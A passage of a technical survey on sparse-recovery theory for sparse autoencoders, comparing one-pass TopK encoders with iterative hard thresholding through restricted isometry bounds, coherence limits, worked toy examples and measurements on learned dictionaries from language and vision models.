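The theorem of Blumensath and Davies bounds the error after t iterations by 2⁻ᵗ‖z*‖ + 4‖e‖. Without noise, the bound after one step is half the norm of the true code. For a code with 64 coefficients equal to 1, ‖z*‖ is 8 and the bound is 4. Each true atom that the step drops adds 1 to the squared error, which can be as large as 16, so the bound allows up to 16 of the 64 atoms to be missing. The bound falls to 1 after three steps, which allows one missing atom, and to 0.5 after four, which allows none.

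Much of this is slack in the proof. With z = 0, b = 0 and no noise, u equals DᵀDz*. Consider the s true positions together with one false position. On these s + 1 positions, u differs from z* by a vector of length at most δ_{s+1}‖z*‖. For the false atom to outrank a true one, the errors at their two positions must add up to at least z_min, the smallest true coefficient. That takes an error vector of length at least z_min/√2. One step therefore ranks every true atom above every false one whenever

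δ_{s+1} < z_min/(√2·‖z*‖).

When all s coefficients are equal, the right-hand side is 1/√(2s), which is 0.088 for s = 64. Blumensath and Davies already require δ₁₉₂ < 0.067 when k = 64. Under their condition, one step therefore finds all 64 atoms, and later steps only correct the coefficients.

The one-step condition becomes stricter as s grows, because 1/√(2s) shrinks, while the limit for the full iteration stays at 0.618 when k = s. The number of rows a random dictionary needs grows as r/δ², ignoring the logarithm, so it is proportional to s for the full iteration and to s² for the one-step condition. Unequal coefficients make the one-step condition stricter still, because they lower z_min relative to ‖z*‖, but they don't affect the convergence condition for IHT.

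A small example has this problem. Take four atoms in three dimensions,

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (½, 0, √3/2), d₄ = (−½, 0, √3/2),

and let x = d₁ + 0.4d₂, so that s = 2. The inner products of x with the atoms are (1, 0.4, 0.5, −0.5). The third atom is inactive, but it overlaps with d₁ enough to outrank d₂. Running nonnegative IHT from zero gives these codes:

| Step | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
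|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.4, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0.125, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.94, 0.4, 0, 0) |
| 5 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0.031, 0) |

With k = 2, the correct value, the first step picks d₁ and d₃. The residual then points away from d₃ and towards d₂, so the second step replaces d₃ with d₂. The third step recovers the true code exactly.

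With k = 3, the first step includes both true atoms but also gives d₃ a coefficient of 0.5, larger than the true coefficient of d₂. IHT divides this false coefficient by four every two steps, whereas a TopK encoder with rows equal to the atoms would leave it at 0.5. A user who reads features off the code would conclude that d₃ is active, and more strongly than d₂.

With k = 1, the code never includes d₂. The residual after the first step is exactly 0.4d₂, but 0.4 is less than the coefficient of d₁, so thresholding keeps d₁ and drops d₂. More iterations don't help here, though they do when k is too large.

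No theorem promised the successes. Since d₃ = d₁ + d₄, three of the atoms are linearly dependent, which makes δ₃ at least one.

### What a learned encoder can change

The false response in the example comes from the overlap between d₃ and d₁. An encoder row does not have to equal its atom, so we can replace the row for d₃ with w = (0, 0, 2/√3), which still has inner product 1 with d₃ but has inner product 0 with d₁. The encoder's outputs for x are then (1, 0.4, 0, −0.5), and one pass with k = 2 or k = 3 gives the exact code. A learned encoder can therefore outperform Dᵀ in one step.

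Garg and colleagues give a general explanation of why rows and atoms can differ. The response of row i to feature j is the inner product of that row with atom j. An accurate linear readout requires each row to be nearly orthogonal to the atoms of other features, but does not require it to be parallel to its own atom. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all the atoms point in nearly the same direction and each row is nearly orthogonal to its own atom, yet the readout is still accurate. This works only if the rows and atoms are long. When both have length close to one, each row must align with its own atom for the readout to be accurate.

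Removing interference this way makes the encoder more sensitive to noise. The row w has length 1.155, so if the noise is equally strong in every dimension, its effect on the output is 15% larger than with d₃ as the row. Among all rows whose inner product with an atom is 1, the atom itself is the shortest.

The new row w also has inner product 1 with d₄, whereas d₃ has inner product ½ with it. Because d₃ = d₁ + d₄, any row's inner products with d₁ and d₄ add up to its inner product with d₃. If that sum is 1, at least one of the two is ½ or more. Using d₃ as the row splits this interference equally between d₁ and d₄, and using w moves all of it to d₄. For the input d₄ + 0.4d₂, the encoder with row w outputs (−0.5, 0.4, 1, 1), so with k = 2 it keeps d₃ and d₄, both with coefficient 1, and drops d₂. IHT from zero still finds the true code in three steps.

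The better row depends on how often d₁ and d₄ occur. If d₄ is rare in the training data, w gives a lower average error, but the encoder will do badly on the few inputs that contain d₄. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, in which an encoder learns which features occurred together in training, whereas a solver that starts afresh on each input does not depend on the training data once it has the dictionary.

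The one-step argument carries over to learned rows with W_encD − I in place of DᵀD − I. What a single pass can recover then depends on how close W_encD is to the identity on any s + 1 positions, so the restricted isometry constant δ_r of D is no longer enough to determine it. A small δ_r is still useful for running IHT on the learned atoms, but it gives no guarantee for an encoder whose rows differ from those atoms.

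### Makhzani and Frey's justification

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) used IHT to motivate the design that Gao and colleagues later scaled up. Makhzani and Frey trained it on small images, with the same matrix as encoder and decoder. Their argument starts from a variant called iterative thresholding with inversion, which selects k positions and then fits their coefficients by least squares, as Hard Thresholding Pursuit does.

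They present training as an approximation to this algorithm combined with dictionary learning. The forward pass runs only the first step, which selects the k largest entries of Dᵀx. Solving the second step's least-squares problem exactly would require the pseudoinverse of the selected atoms, which takes a lot of computation to find for every input. They replace this with one gradient step on the encoder matrix and take a gradient step on the dictionary at the same time. Ordinary backpropagation through the k selected units performs both gradient steps.

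The least-squares step would have removed the false coefficient in the four-atom example without further iterations. With k = 3, the first selection gives d₁, d₂ and d₃, and fitting x on those atoms gives the coefficients 1, 0.4 and 0. Without noise, least squares returns the exact code whenever the selected atoms include every true atom and are linearly independent, no matter how many extra atoms are selected.

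A single encoder matrix can't do this for every input, because the pseudoinverse depends on which atoms the first step selects. The least-squares row for d₃ is (0, 0, 1.155) if the first step selects d₁ and d₃, but (1, 0, 0.577) if it selects d₃ and d₄. Gradient steps on a shared encoder can only produce a compromise between such rows.

For the selection step, Makhzani and Frey prove a recovery theorem. Let x = Dz*, where the atoms have length one and z* has s positive coefficients between z_min and z_max. If

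sμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max),

then the s largest entries of Dᵀx are at the true positions. The proof compares the smallest possible output at a true position with the largest possible one at a false position. At a true position i, the output is zᵢ* plus the interference from the s − 1 other active atoms, each of which contributes at most μz_max in absolute value. The output is therefore at least

z_min − (s − 1)μz_max,

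which is more than z_min/2 under the condition. At a false position, all s active atoms interfere, and the output is at most sμz_max, which is no more than z_min/2. Every true atom therefore ranks above every false one.

The condition depends on s but not on k. If it holds, the k largest outputs include all the true atoms for every k ≥ s, so overestimating the sparsity doesn't weaken this part of the guarantee. The IHT theorems are more restrictive because they impose a condition on groups of 2k + s atoms in D, which becomes stricter as k grows. But the k − s extra atoms in the TopK code may have coefficients as large as z_min/2, and no later step shrinks them. Makhzani and Frey kept more units when using a trained autoencoder than when training it. They chose the larger number on validation data and found that it slightly improved classification, which is a different goal from finding the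 true atoms.

### How many active atoms the theorem covers

GPT-2 small has width d = 768. With n = 4,096 atoms, the Welch bound gives μ ≥ 0.0325. When all coefficients are equal, the theorem requires sμ ≤ ½, so it covers at most s = 15, and only for a dictionary that reaches the Welch bound. If the smallest coefficient is a fifth of the largest, the limit drops to 3. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, μ is typically about 0.19, so the theorem covers at most s = 2, even with equal coefficients.

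Learning the encoder separately doesn't remove the limit of 15. Suppose each encoder row has an inner product of exactly 1 with its own feature's atom. The proof then holds with μ replaced by the largest cross-response, meaning the largest absolute inner product between a row and another feature's atom. The matrix W_encD has n ones on its diagonal and rank at most d, so its squared entries add up to at least n²/d. Its largest off-diagonal entry must therefore have absolute value at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), which is the Welch bound again. Learned rows can bring the largest cross-response below the coherence of a particular dictionary, but not below this bound.

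Makhzani and Frey argue that when a trained autoencoder's reconstruction error goes to zero, x ≈ Dz holds and the k largest entries of Dᵀx give the support, so the learned dictionary "must be sufficiently incoherent". This treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one. Their theorem shows that one-step selection succeeds when coherence is low, but it does not rule out success with a highly coherent dictionary.

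For example, let every input be a positive multiple of a single atom, and let k = 1. An atom has inner product 1 with itself and less than 1 with any other atom, so one step always selects the right atom and reconstructs the input perfectly. This holds even if two atoms are one degree apart, which makes μ about 0.9998. The theorem would require μ ≤ ½ here. The perfect reconstruction depends on the nearly parallel atoms never being active together, which is a property of the data that μ does not measure.

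The argument also depends on the autoencoder selecting the support that generated x. Zero reconstruction error does not establish this, as the code (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the earlier three-atom example shows. Autoencoders trained on language models also have reconstruction error far from zero, so the premise of zero error fails too. Finding out whether a learned dictionary is incoherent therefore requires measuring it.

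### Most inputs instead of all inputs

Coherence bounds assume that every active atom overlaps the others as much as the most overlapping pair in the dictionary does, and that all the overlaps push an output in the same direction. For most inputs the overlaps differ in sign and largely cancel. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an inner product with mean zero and variance 1/d, so the interference from s atoms with coefficients of 1 is typically about √(s/d). For s = 15 and d = 768 that is 0.14, while the worst-case bound sμ for the same random dictionary is about 2.9.

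Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this precise for random dictionaries. Fix a support of s atoms, let the coefficients be at most 1 in absolute value, and draw the atoms independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. For any one output, the probability that the interference reaches ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/(2s)). Adding this up over all n outputs shows that every output is within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − p, if

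d ≥ (2s/ε²)·ln(2n/p).

With coefficients equal to 1, ε = ½ is enough to separate true atoms from false ones. For d = 768, n = 4,096 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula allows s = 7, compared with 2 from the coherence theorem for a typical random dictionary. For d = 4,096 and n = 65,536, it allows 31, compared with about 5. The number of dimensions required grows in proportion to s, rather than s² as in the coherence theorem.

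This result draws a new dictionary for each support, but an autoencoder has one dictionary for all its inputs. *Why Gabor Frames?* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2010) analyses a fixed dictionary D. It assumes that the s active atoms are a uniformly random subset of the n atoms, and it allows any coefficients. One of its procedures is given the true sparsity s and keeps the s entries of Dᵀx that are largest in absolute value.

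Their theorem requires two properties of D. The worst-case coherence μ must be at most 0.1/√(2 log n). The average coherence, which is the largest absolute value of any atom's mean signed inner product with the other atoms, must be at most μ/√d. Both quantities are easy to compute, unlike a restricted isometry constant. One-step selection then finds the exact support with probability at least 1 − 6/n if s ≤ d/(2 log n) and the smallest coefficient is large enough. Without noise, it is large enough if z_min², divided by the average squared coefficient, exceeds about 800·s·μ²·log n. If μ is near 1/√d and the coefficients are similar in size, s can therefore be of order d/log n, whereas arguments that use only worst-case coherence allow s of order √d.

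The theorem's constants prevent it from applying directly to autoencoders of typical size. For n = 4,096, it requires μ ≤ 0.0245, but the Welch bound for d = 768 is 0.0325, so no dictionary of this shape qualifies. Even at the Welch bound, the condition on the coefficients would fail for s = 1. Bajwa and colleagues say that simulations suggest at least one of their constants is conservative. Only the rate at which s can grow with d carries over to autoencoders.

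The theorem separates finding the support from determining the coefficients, two tasks that the restricted isometry property treats together. One-step selection can find the right support even when the active atoms are linearly dependent and no method could determine their coefficients uniquely. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that finding the support is inherently easier than reconstructing the signal. A one-pass encoder might therefore identify features correctly in a dictionary that fails every condition in the IHT theorems.

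They also compare keeping a fixed number of entries with keeping every entry above a fixed threshold. They prefer the first when the true sparsity s is known and recommend the second when s is hard to estimate. Setting the threshold requires knowing the noise level and the signal-to-noise ratio, but not s. Under the same conditions on D, and with s ≤ d/(2 log n), with high probability their threshold selects no false atoms and keeps every true atom that is strong enough. This guarantee fails for keeping k entries when k exceeds s, because at least k − s of the selected atoms must be false unless their outputs are zero or negative. On this analysis, a JumpReLU encoder suits unknown sparsity better than a TopK encoder.

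Both average-case results assume that which atoms are active does not depend on their directions. Features of text are unlikely to satisfy this. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. When both are active, the overlap raises both outputs and helps the encoder select them, but when only "Christmas" is active, as in "Christmas in July", the same overlap produces a false response for "December". Averages over random supports give such pairs almost no weight.

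### Linear and nonlinear decoding

Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions linear decoding needs grows nearly quadratically in s. For one linear map to read every coefficient to within ε on every sparse input, order s²·log n dimensions are enough and order (s²/log s)·log(n/s) are necessary. Nonlinear methods need order s·log(n/s).

The upper bound uses the same calculation as Makhzani and Frey's theorem. Once d is of order s²·log n, a random dictionary has μ below ε/s, so the interference from s atoms adds up to less than ε.

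The lower bound has to rule out every possible encoder as well as every dictionary. Garg and colleagues again consider the matrix W_encD, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank is at most d. By a theorem of Alon, such a matrix must have a sizeable off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. They apply the theorem to every large subset of the features, so each such subset contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a result about how many edges a graph must have, then implies that one row has at least 2s off-diagonal entries larger than ε/s in absolute value. At least s of these have the same sign, so an input that activates just those s features causes an error of more than ε in the row's output.

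Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU changes little. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either 0 or 1 when the encoder only has to decide whether each feature is active, by comparing each output with a threshold chosen in advance. Vompa concludes that standard sparse autoencoders remain within the limits of linear decoding. That follows directly for ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, but the published proof does not cover TopK, because its cutoff is the k-th largest output and changes with every input. For example, adding the same vector to every encoder row shifts all outputs by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged, so TopK tolerates some errors that a fixed threshold does not.

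Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active at once. They calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A model with 4,096 dimensions would have enough for the first but far too few for the second. These figures come from the formulas s·log(n/s) and (s²/log s)·log(n/s) with the unknown constants set to one, so they show how different the growth rates are but don't predict where real decoders fail.

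Vompa's formula grows only in proportion to s and covers only typical inputs. With explicit constants, it still requires about 15,300 dimensions for the same million features and s = 100, with ε = ½ and a 1% chance of failure. The random construction in Garg and colleagues' upper bound needs 2.6 million dimensions, but all the atoms could be perpendicular in one million. Its guarantee for every input is therefore of no use at this size.

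The linear rate in Vompa's theorem is compatible with the quadratic lower bound because the lower bound applies when one dictionary and one linear map must work for every set of s active features, while the theorem allows failures on a small fraction of cases. Shi and colleagues note that bounds on superposition that seem to conflict often differ in the allowed decoder, the assumed distribution of feature values or the permitted error.

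Which bound is relevant to a TopK encoder depends on which inputs matter to the user. On typical combinations of features, one pass can in principle handle a number of active atoms that grows almost in proportion to d. If every combination matters, including rare ones, a linear readout with fixed thresholds is limited to roughly √d active atoms, whereas IHT with a suitable dictionary can still reach order d/log n. Vompa's IHT-SAE combines the two approaches by computing a first guess with learned rows and then correcting it with a few IHT steps.

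## Can a learned dictionary satisfy the restricted isometry property?

The guarantees for IHT require δ_r to be small for groups of about 3k atoms. When k equals the true sparsity s, Shen and Li require δ_{3k} ≤ 0.22 for the error to halve at every iteration. When k = 2s, Adcock and colleagues require only δ_{3k} < 1/√3, about 0.577, but guarantee only slower convergence. Many autoencoders cannot meet the 0.22 limit however they are trained, because 3k is too large compared with d.

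### A floor for every dictionary

Take any n atoms of length one in d dimensions. As with W_encD earlier, the squared entries of DᵀD add up to at least n²/d, because its eigenvalues add up to n and at most d of them are nonzero. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries, n(n − 1), shows that the average squared inner product between two different atoms is at least

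(n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) derives the Welch bound from the same inequality.

The average also limits δ_r. At least one group S of r atoms has an average squared inner product no smaller than that of the whole dictionary. Let λ₁, …, λ_r be the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S, the matrix of inner products within this group. Each λᵢ is the squared length of Dv for some code v of length one on S, so δ_r is at least |λᵢ − 1|. The mean squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 is

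(1/r) Σ(λᵢ − 1)² = (r − 1) × (average squared inner product in S),

and the largest distance is at least the square root of this mean. Therefore

δ_r ≥ √((r − 1)(n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with d = 768, n = 4,096 and k = 40 on Pythia-160M, a small language model. For these sizes and r = 3k = 120, the floor is 0.355, so no dictionary of this shape satisfies the 0.22 condition. Scaling the whole dictionary down, as Blumensath and Davies do, lowers the floor only to 0.334. The floor drops below 0.22 when k is 15 or less, and it rules out the 0.577 condition only when k exceeds 105.

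Overestimating the sparsity relaxes Shen and Li's limit, but not enough to help much here. If k stays at 40 and the true sparsity s is smaller, their theorem requires δ_{80+s} ≤ 1/√(8ν), where ν falls as k/s grows. The floor is above this limit unless s is at most 4, or at most 6 with the best rescaling. The theorem could therefore cover this autoencoder only if k were many times larger than s.

### Random dictionaries

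A dictionary that stays above the floor may still be far from it. Random directions are a useful comparison, since random matrices are the standard examples of matrices with small δ_r. For r random unit vectors in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products lie roughly between (1 − √(r/d))² and (1 + √(r/d))². A typical group therefore gives

δ_r ≳ (1 + √(r/d))² − 1.

This underestimates δ_r, because δ_r depends on the worst group rather than a typical one. Rescaling the dictionary to centre the eigenvalues on 1 reduces the estimate to 2√(r/d)/(1 + r/d).

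| d | n | k | r = 3k | Floor for any dictionary | Typical random group | Same group, best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 120 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 3,072 | 32,768 | 32 | 96 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3,072 | 32,768 | 128 | 384 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

All three random dictionaries fail the 0.22 condition, even after rescaling. The dictionary with d = 768 and k = 40 and the one with d = 3,072 and k = 128 also fail the 0.577 condition. Only the dictionary with d = 3,072 and k = 32 has a typical group below 0.577.

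The worst group for those sizes is considerably worse. Take any one atom and the 95 others that overlap it most. Out of 32,767 candidates, these 95 have inner products with it of about 0.059 on average, ignoring signs, while the typical size is 0.018. Now choose a code of length one that puts half its squared length on the first atom and spreads the other half evenly over the 95, with signs that make every overlap add. The squared length of Dv is then about

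1 + √95 × 0.059 + ½ × 94 × 0.059² ≈ 1.74,

so δ₉₆ is at least 0.74. If we flip the sign of the first coefficient, the squared length is about 0.59. The best rescaling for these two codes brings the constant down to 0.49, so a random dictionary of this shape might still satisfy the weaker condition, but only after rescaling.

### Why trained atoms overlap

Training separates most pairs of atoms, because overlapping atoms cause false responses in a one-pass encoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared four one-pass designs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and TopK learned the least coherent dictionary. In the companion paper *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the inner products between TopK atoms trained on vision models cluster sharply around zero. But a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has over eight million pairs, and a single nearly parallel pair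 brings δ_r close to 1.

Some of these pairs are the opposite atoms that nonnegative codes need for features that can be positive or negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds such pairs mainly among atoms that fire on a large share of tokens. It compares each atom with every other atom, multiplies the cosine similarity of their encoder rows by the cosine similarity of the atoms themselves, and takes the largest product as the atom's score. Most atoms that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Neither cosine can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the inner product of the atoms in such a pair, and therefore δ₂, must be at least 0.9 in absolute value. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the pairs from the training objective in a simplified setting, where the best nonnegative autoencoder gives a rarely active variable one atom and a frequently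 active one two opposite atoms.

Opposite atoms do less harm than these values of δ₂ suggest. D maps two codes to the same vector only if one code equals the other plus equal amounts of both atoms, which cancel. If the encoder's rows for these atoms are also opposite, it never gives both atoms a positive output, so its codes avoid this case.

Near-duplicates that point the same way are more serious, because a code that uses one gives almost the same x as a code that uses the other. Training favors removing some of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that two atoms with the same encoder row fire together with the same strength, so a single atom in the direction of their sum can replace both. In a TopK autoencoder, this frees one of the k places. The argument doesn't apply to similar atoms that fire on different inputs.

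A feature that occupies more than one dimension can produce such atoms. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models features that each span a subspace and have several atoms assigned to them. Suppose an autoencoder spreads 20 atoms evenly around a circle in a plane. Neighbouring atoms are then 18 degrees apart and have inner product 0.95. Any three atoms are linearly dependent, so δ₃ is at least 1.

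Parent and child features, such as "animal" and "dog", cause another kind of overlap. Suppose their true directions p and c are perpendicular, and the child occurs only when the parent does. An autoencoder can represent both with one atom in the direction p + c, which frees one of its k active atoms for another feature. The combined atom has inner product 0.71 with the parent's own atom, so δ₂ is at least 0.71. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested this on artificial data with 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. With low interference, autoencoders using ReLU or BatchTopK aligned the children's atoms with the parent's.

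The choice of k also affects how much the learned atoms overlap. In toy models, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms was lowest when the autoencoder's sparsity matched the true sparsity.

Penalizing overlap between atoms can reduce it. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 atoms and k = 20 on Gemma 2 2B, adding the sum of squared inner products between atoms to the loss. On random samples of 1,024 active atoms, this sum fell steadily as they increased the penalty's weight from zero. They then fine-tuned the language model around each autoencoder, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between penalty weights. This suggests that much of the overlap isn't needed for the task. *C²R* (2026) measures each atom's largest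 cosine similarity to any other atom and averages over atoms. Its penalty makes this average significantly lower than in BatchTopK autoencoders.

A lower average squared inner product between atoms doesn't guarantee a small δ_r. Adding one exact duplicate to a dictionary of 4,096 atoms hardly changes that average, but it sets δ₂ to 1.

### Checking a trained dictionary

With n = 4,096, a direct check would examine about 10²³⁴ groups of 120 atoms. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) proves that computing δ_r is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every matrix in polynomial time. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) shows that testing whether δ_r is below a given value is also NP-hard, because a fast test would also solve the subset sum problem. *Approximately certifying the restricted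 isometry property is hard* (2017) proves that testing remains hard at every δ between 0 and 1 even when a small margin of error is allowed.

Since these results concern the worst matrix, a particular dictionary may be easier to check. Showing that a dictionary fails can be very easy, since one pair of atoms with an inner product above 0.577 violates both conditions, apart from rescaling. Showing that it passes is difficult. The coherence bound, δ_r ≤ (r − 1)μ, can establish the RIP only for k up to order √d, although Shi and colleagues note that the RIP can hold for much larger k.

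In practice the coherence bound works only for much smaller k. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) searched numerically for 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions with the lowest possible coherence. After six hours on an A100 GPU, the search reached μ = 0.066. The Welch bound is 0.036, and random directions have a coherence of a little over 0.2. With μ = 0.066, the coherence bound proves the 0.22 condition only for groups of up to four atoms, which allows k = 1. For the 0.577 condition, it allows k = 3.

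Another approach is to design the dictionary so that a related property holds. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts each atom to nonzero entries in q of the d coordinates, chosen at random before training. Suppose every group of up to 2k atoms has nonzero entries in at least (1 − ε)q different coordinates per atom, and no atom concentrates its weight on a few of its coordinates. Then multiplying a 2k-sparse code by D cannot shrink its sum of absolute values too much, so two different k-sparse codes never give the same x. The exact requirement is 2β²ε < 1, where β is √q times the largest absolute entry of any atom and is always at least 1.

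This property concerns sums of absolute values, so it doesn't satisfy the conditions of the IHT theorems, and checking it is NP-hard. The property can also be impossible to satisfy at the sizes people use. Mendoza-Smith's main experiments use d = 512 and k = 64. A group of 128 atoms can touch at most 512 coordinates, or four per atom, so (1 − ε)q is at most 4. The theorem needs ε < ½, so it cannot apply when q is 8 or more. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design and does not claim it covers the trained autoencoders.

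### Only the combinations that occur

Most groups of 120 atoms never appear together in a language model's activations, so arguably D needs to preserve lengths only on combinations that do occur. Nelson and colleagues make this precise with their approximate RIP. Let S be the union of the supports of the codes for two independently drawn inputs, which contains at most 2k atoms. D has the approximate RIP at level δ if, for almost every such S, D changes the squared length of every code on S by at most a fraction δ. The definition uses two supports because the difference between two codes can be nonzero on both. If δ is below 1, no two different codes on observed supports give the same x. Nelson and colleagues use the approximate RIP in a theorem about whether separate training runs find the same features.

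To estimate it, they compute

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ(λᵢ − 1)²,

the mean squared distance from 1 of the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S, and average it over inputs. Computing this for every pair of inputs would take too long, so they use one input at a time and let S contain the 2k encoder outputs that are largest in absolute value. Atoms that nearly make the top k tend to overlap with those that do, so they expect this choice to find the most troublesome pairs of supports. They report the following averages for Pythia-160M and for DINOv2, a vision model, with the same d, n and k. The penalty adds their estimate of R(S) to the training loss.

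| Autoencoder | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.163 |
| AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.159 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.114 | 0.130 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.132 | 0.137 |

For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the expected value is 79/768, or 0.103. On artificial data built from random atoms, the estimator gave about 0.10 for the learned dictionaries. The way it selects S therefore does not by itself explain the higher values on real activations. With the penalty, the dictionary for Pythia-160M comes close to the random value, and its reconstruction error rises only from 0.177 to 0.179.

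These averages imply a lower bound on δ. If R(S) averages 0.183, some group of 80 atoms has an R(S) of at least 0.183, so at least one of its eigenvalues differs from 1 by at least √0.183 ≈ 0.43. With the penalty, the same calculation gives 0.34 for Pythia-160M and 0.36 for DINOv2. All these values are above 0.22, although they come from groups of 2k atoms and the IHT condition concerns 3k. None of them rules out the 0.577 condition, but they are root-mean-square deviations, and the largest deviation is probably well above the root mean square. In a random group of 80 atoms, the root mean square is 0.32 and the largest deviation is about 0.75. If the trained dictionary's eigenvalues had a similarly shaped distribution, the largest deviation would be about 1.

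Different kinds of overlap could also produce the same average. One pair of identical or opposite atoms adds 2/80 = 0.025 to R(S), so about three such pairs per group would account for the difference between 0.183 and 0.103. A slight increase in all the overlaps, from a typical inner product of 0.036 to 0.048, would have the same effect. Identical or opposite pairs would make δ equal to 1, whereas a slight increase in all the overlaps might leave it moderate. Opposite atoms alone probably don't explain the difference, because AbsTopK, which doesn't need them, has the same average.

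The IHT proof supports checking fewer combinations, because for a given input it uses only the atoms in the true code, the current code and the next code. In the earlier four-atom example, the proof guarantees that IHT recovers the code for x = d₁ + 0.4d₂ when k = 2. No theorem seemed to apply there because d₃ = d₁ + d₄ makes δ₃ at least 1. For this input, however, the iteration uses only d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the constant for these three atoms is ½, below the limit of 0.618 for k = s.

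However, observed supports are not enough for this argument. IHT may pass through supports that no trained encoder outputs, and the approximate RIP does not cover them. Recording the supports that IHT visits and calculating the eigenvalues for each would take little compute, but the argument also requires the true support, which is unknown for a language model.

It is also not enough that two similar atoms never fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two atoms can have identical directions and never fire on the same input, even in an autoencoder with perfect reconstruction. No code then contains both atoms, but replacing one with the other gives the same x. The definition by Nelson and colleagues covers this case because it uses the union of two supports, which also covers a parent's atom that switches off whenever the child's atom fires.

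The combinations of atoms that occur in practice may be worse than average. *From Flat to Hierarchical* measures this with the Babel function, the largest total overlap, ignoring signs, between one atom and any r others. In vision models and a small language model trained on children's stories, TopK dictionaries had low Babel values overall, but the atoms active together on an input were often more correlated, as Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December" would suggest. On MNIST, by contrast, Costa and colleagues found that TopK had the lowest overlap of the one-pass designs, both across the whole dictionary and among the atoms it selected.

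Average-case theorems for IHT don't account for the dependence between a learned dictionary and its codes. Cartis and Thompson (2018), in *A new and improved quantitative recovery analysis for iterative hard thresholding algorithms*, fix a code and then draw a random Gaussian D independently of it. They analyze which supports can contain a fixed point of IHT, rather than tracking the error from step to step. For suitable problem sizes and no noise, they show that the true code is the only fixed point. For a version of IHT with a variable step size, they guarantee recovery for codes with about ten times as many nonzero entries as earlier theorems allowed. But training fits a learned dictionary to the same kind of inputs the user wants to decompose, so the atoms and the codes are not independent.

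Finally, the encoder chooses the supports used in these measurements. If it misses a feature whose atom overlaps with that of a stronger feature, the average may never include the true combination, even though a guarantee would be most useful in such cases. Nelson and colleagues therefore do not claim that a dictionary with the approximate RIP recovers the features that generated the data, or that their result extends to inputs unlike the training data.

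## Are network activations sparse combinations plus small noise?

The error bounds for IHT are useful only if e, the part of x that the true sparse code leaves unexplained, is small. For a language model, an autoencoder's reconstruction error gives an idea of the size of e. Nelson and colleagues scale every input and atom to length one and report the average of ‖x − x̂‖². This average is 0.166 for their TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M, with d = 768, n = 4,096 and k = 40. The reconstruction error x − x̂ therefore has a typical length of √0.166, or about 0.41, compared with 1 for the input.

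With ‖e‖ = 0.41, Blumensath and Davies's factor of 5 gives an error bound of 2.04. If the true code has at most k nonzero entries, the factor is 4 and the bound is 1.63. If the remainder is roughly perpendicular to the reconstruction, the reconstruction has length 0.91, and under their condition on D the code that produces it has length at most 0.98. An all-zero code would therefore have an error of at most 0.98, which is smaller than either bound for IHT. The bound starts to improve on the all-zero code only when less than about 6% of the squared length is unexplained.

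The tighter inequality of Shen and Li doesn't rescue the guarantee. When k = s, it limits the final error to

1.618·√(1 + δ)·‖e‖ / (1 − 1.618δ),

where δ is δ_{3k}. With ‖e‖ = 0.41, this is longer than the code whenever δ exceeds about 0.18. The floor on δ₁₂₀ for this dictionary, 0.355, already exceeds that, and at 0.355 the bound is 1.8.

An upper bound this large is uninformative, but recovery may still succeed, because the theorem has to cover the worst possible e and the actual error may be far below the bound. The error depends on what e contains as well as on its length. If e is random noise spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, its inner product with a typical atom is about 0.015, and the largest over all 4,096 atoms is usually below 0.06. Forty equal coefficients with a joint length of 0.91 are each 0.14, well above that noise. But an e of the same length could also be the sum of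 three inactive atoms with coefficients of 0.24, and all three would then rank above the true atoms.

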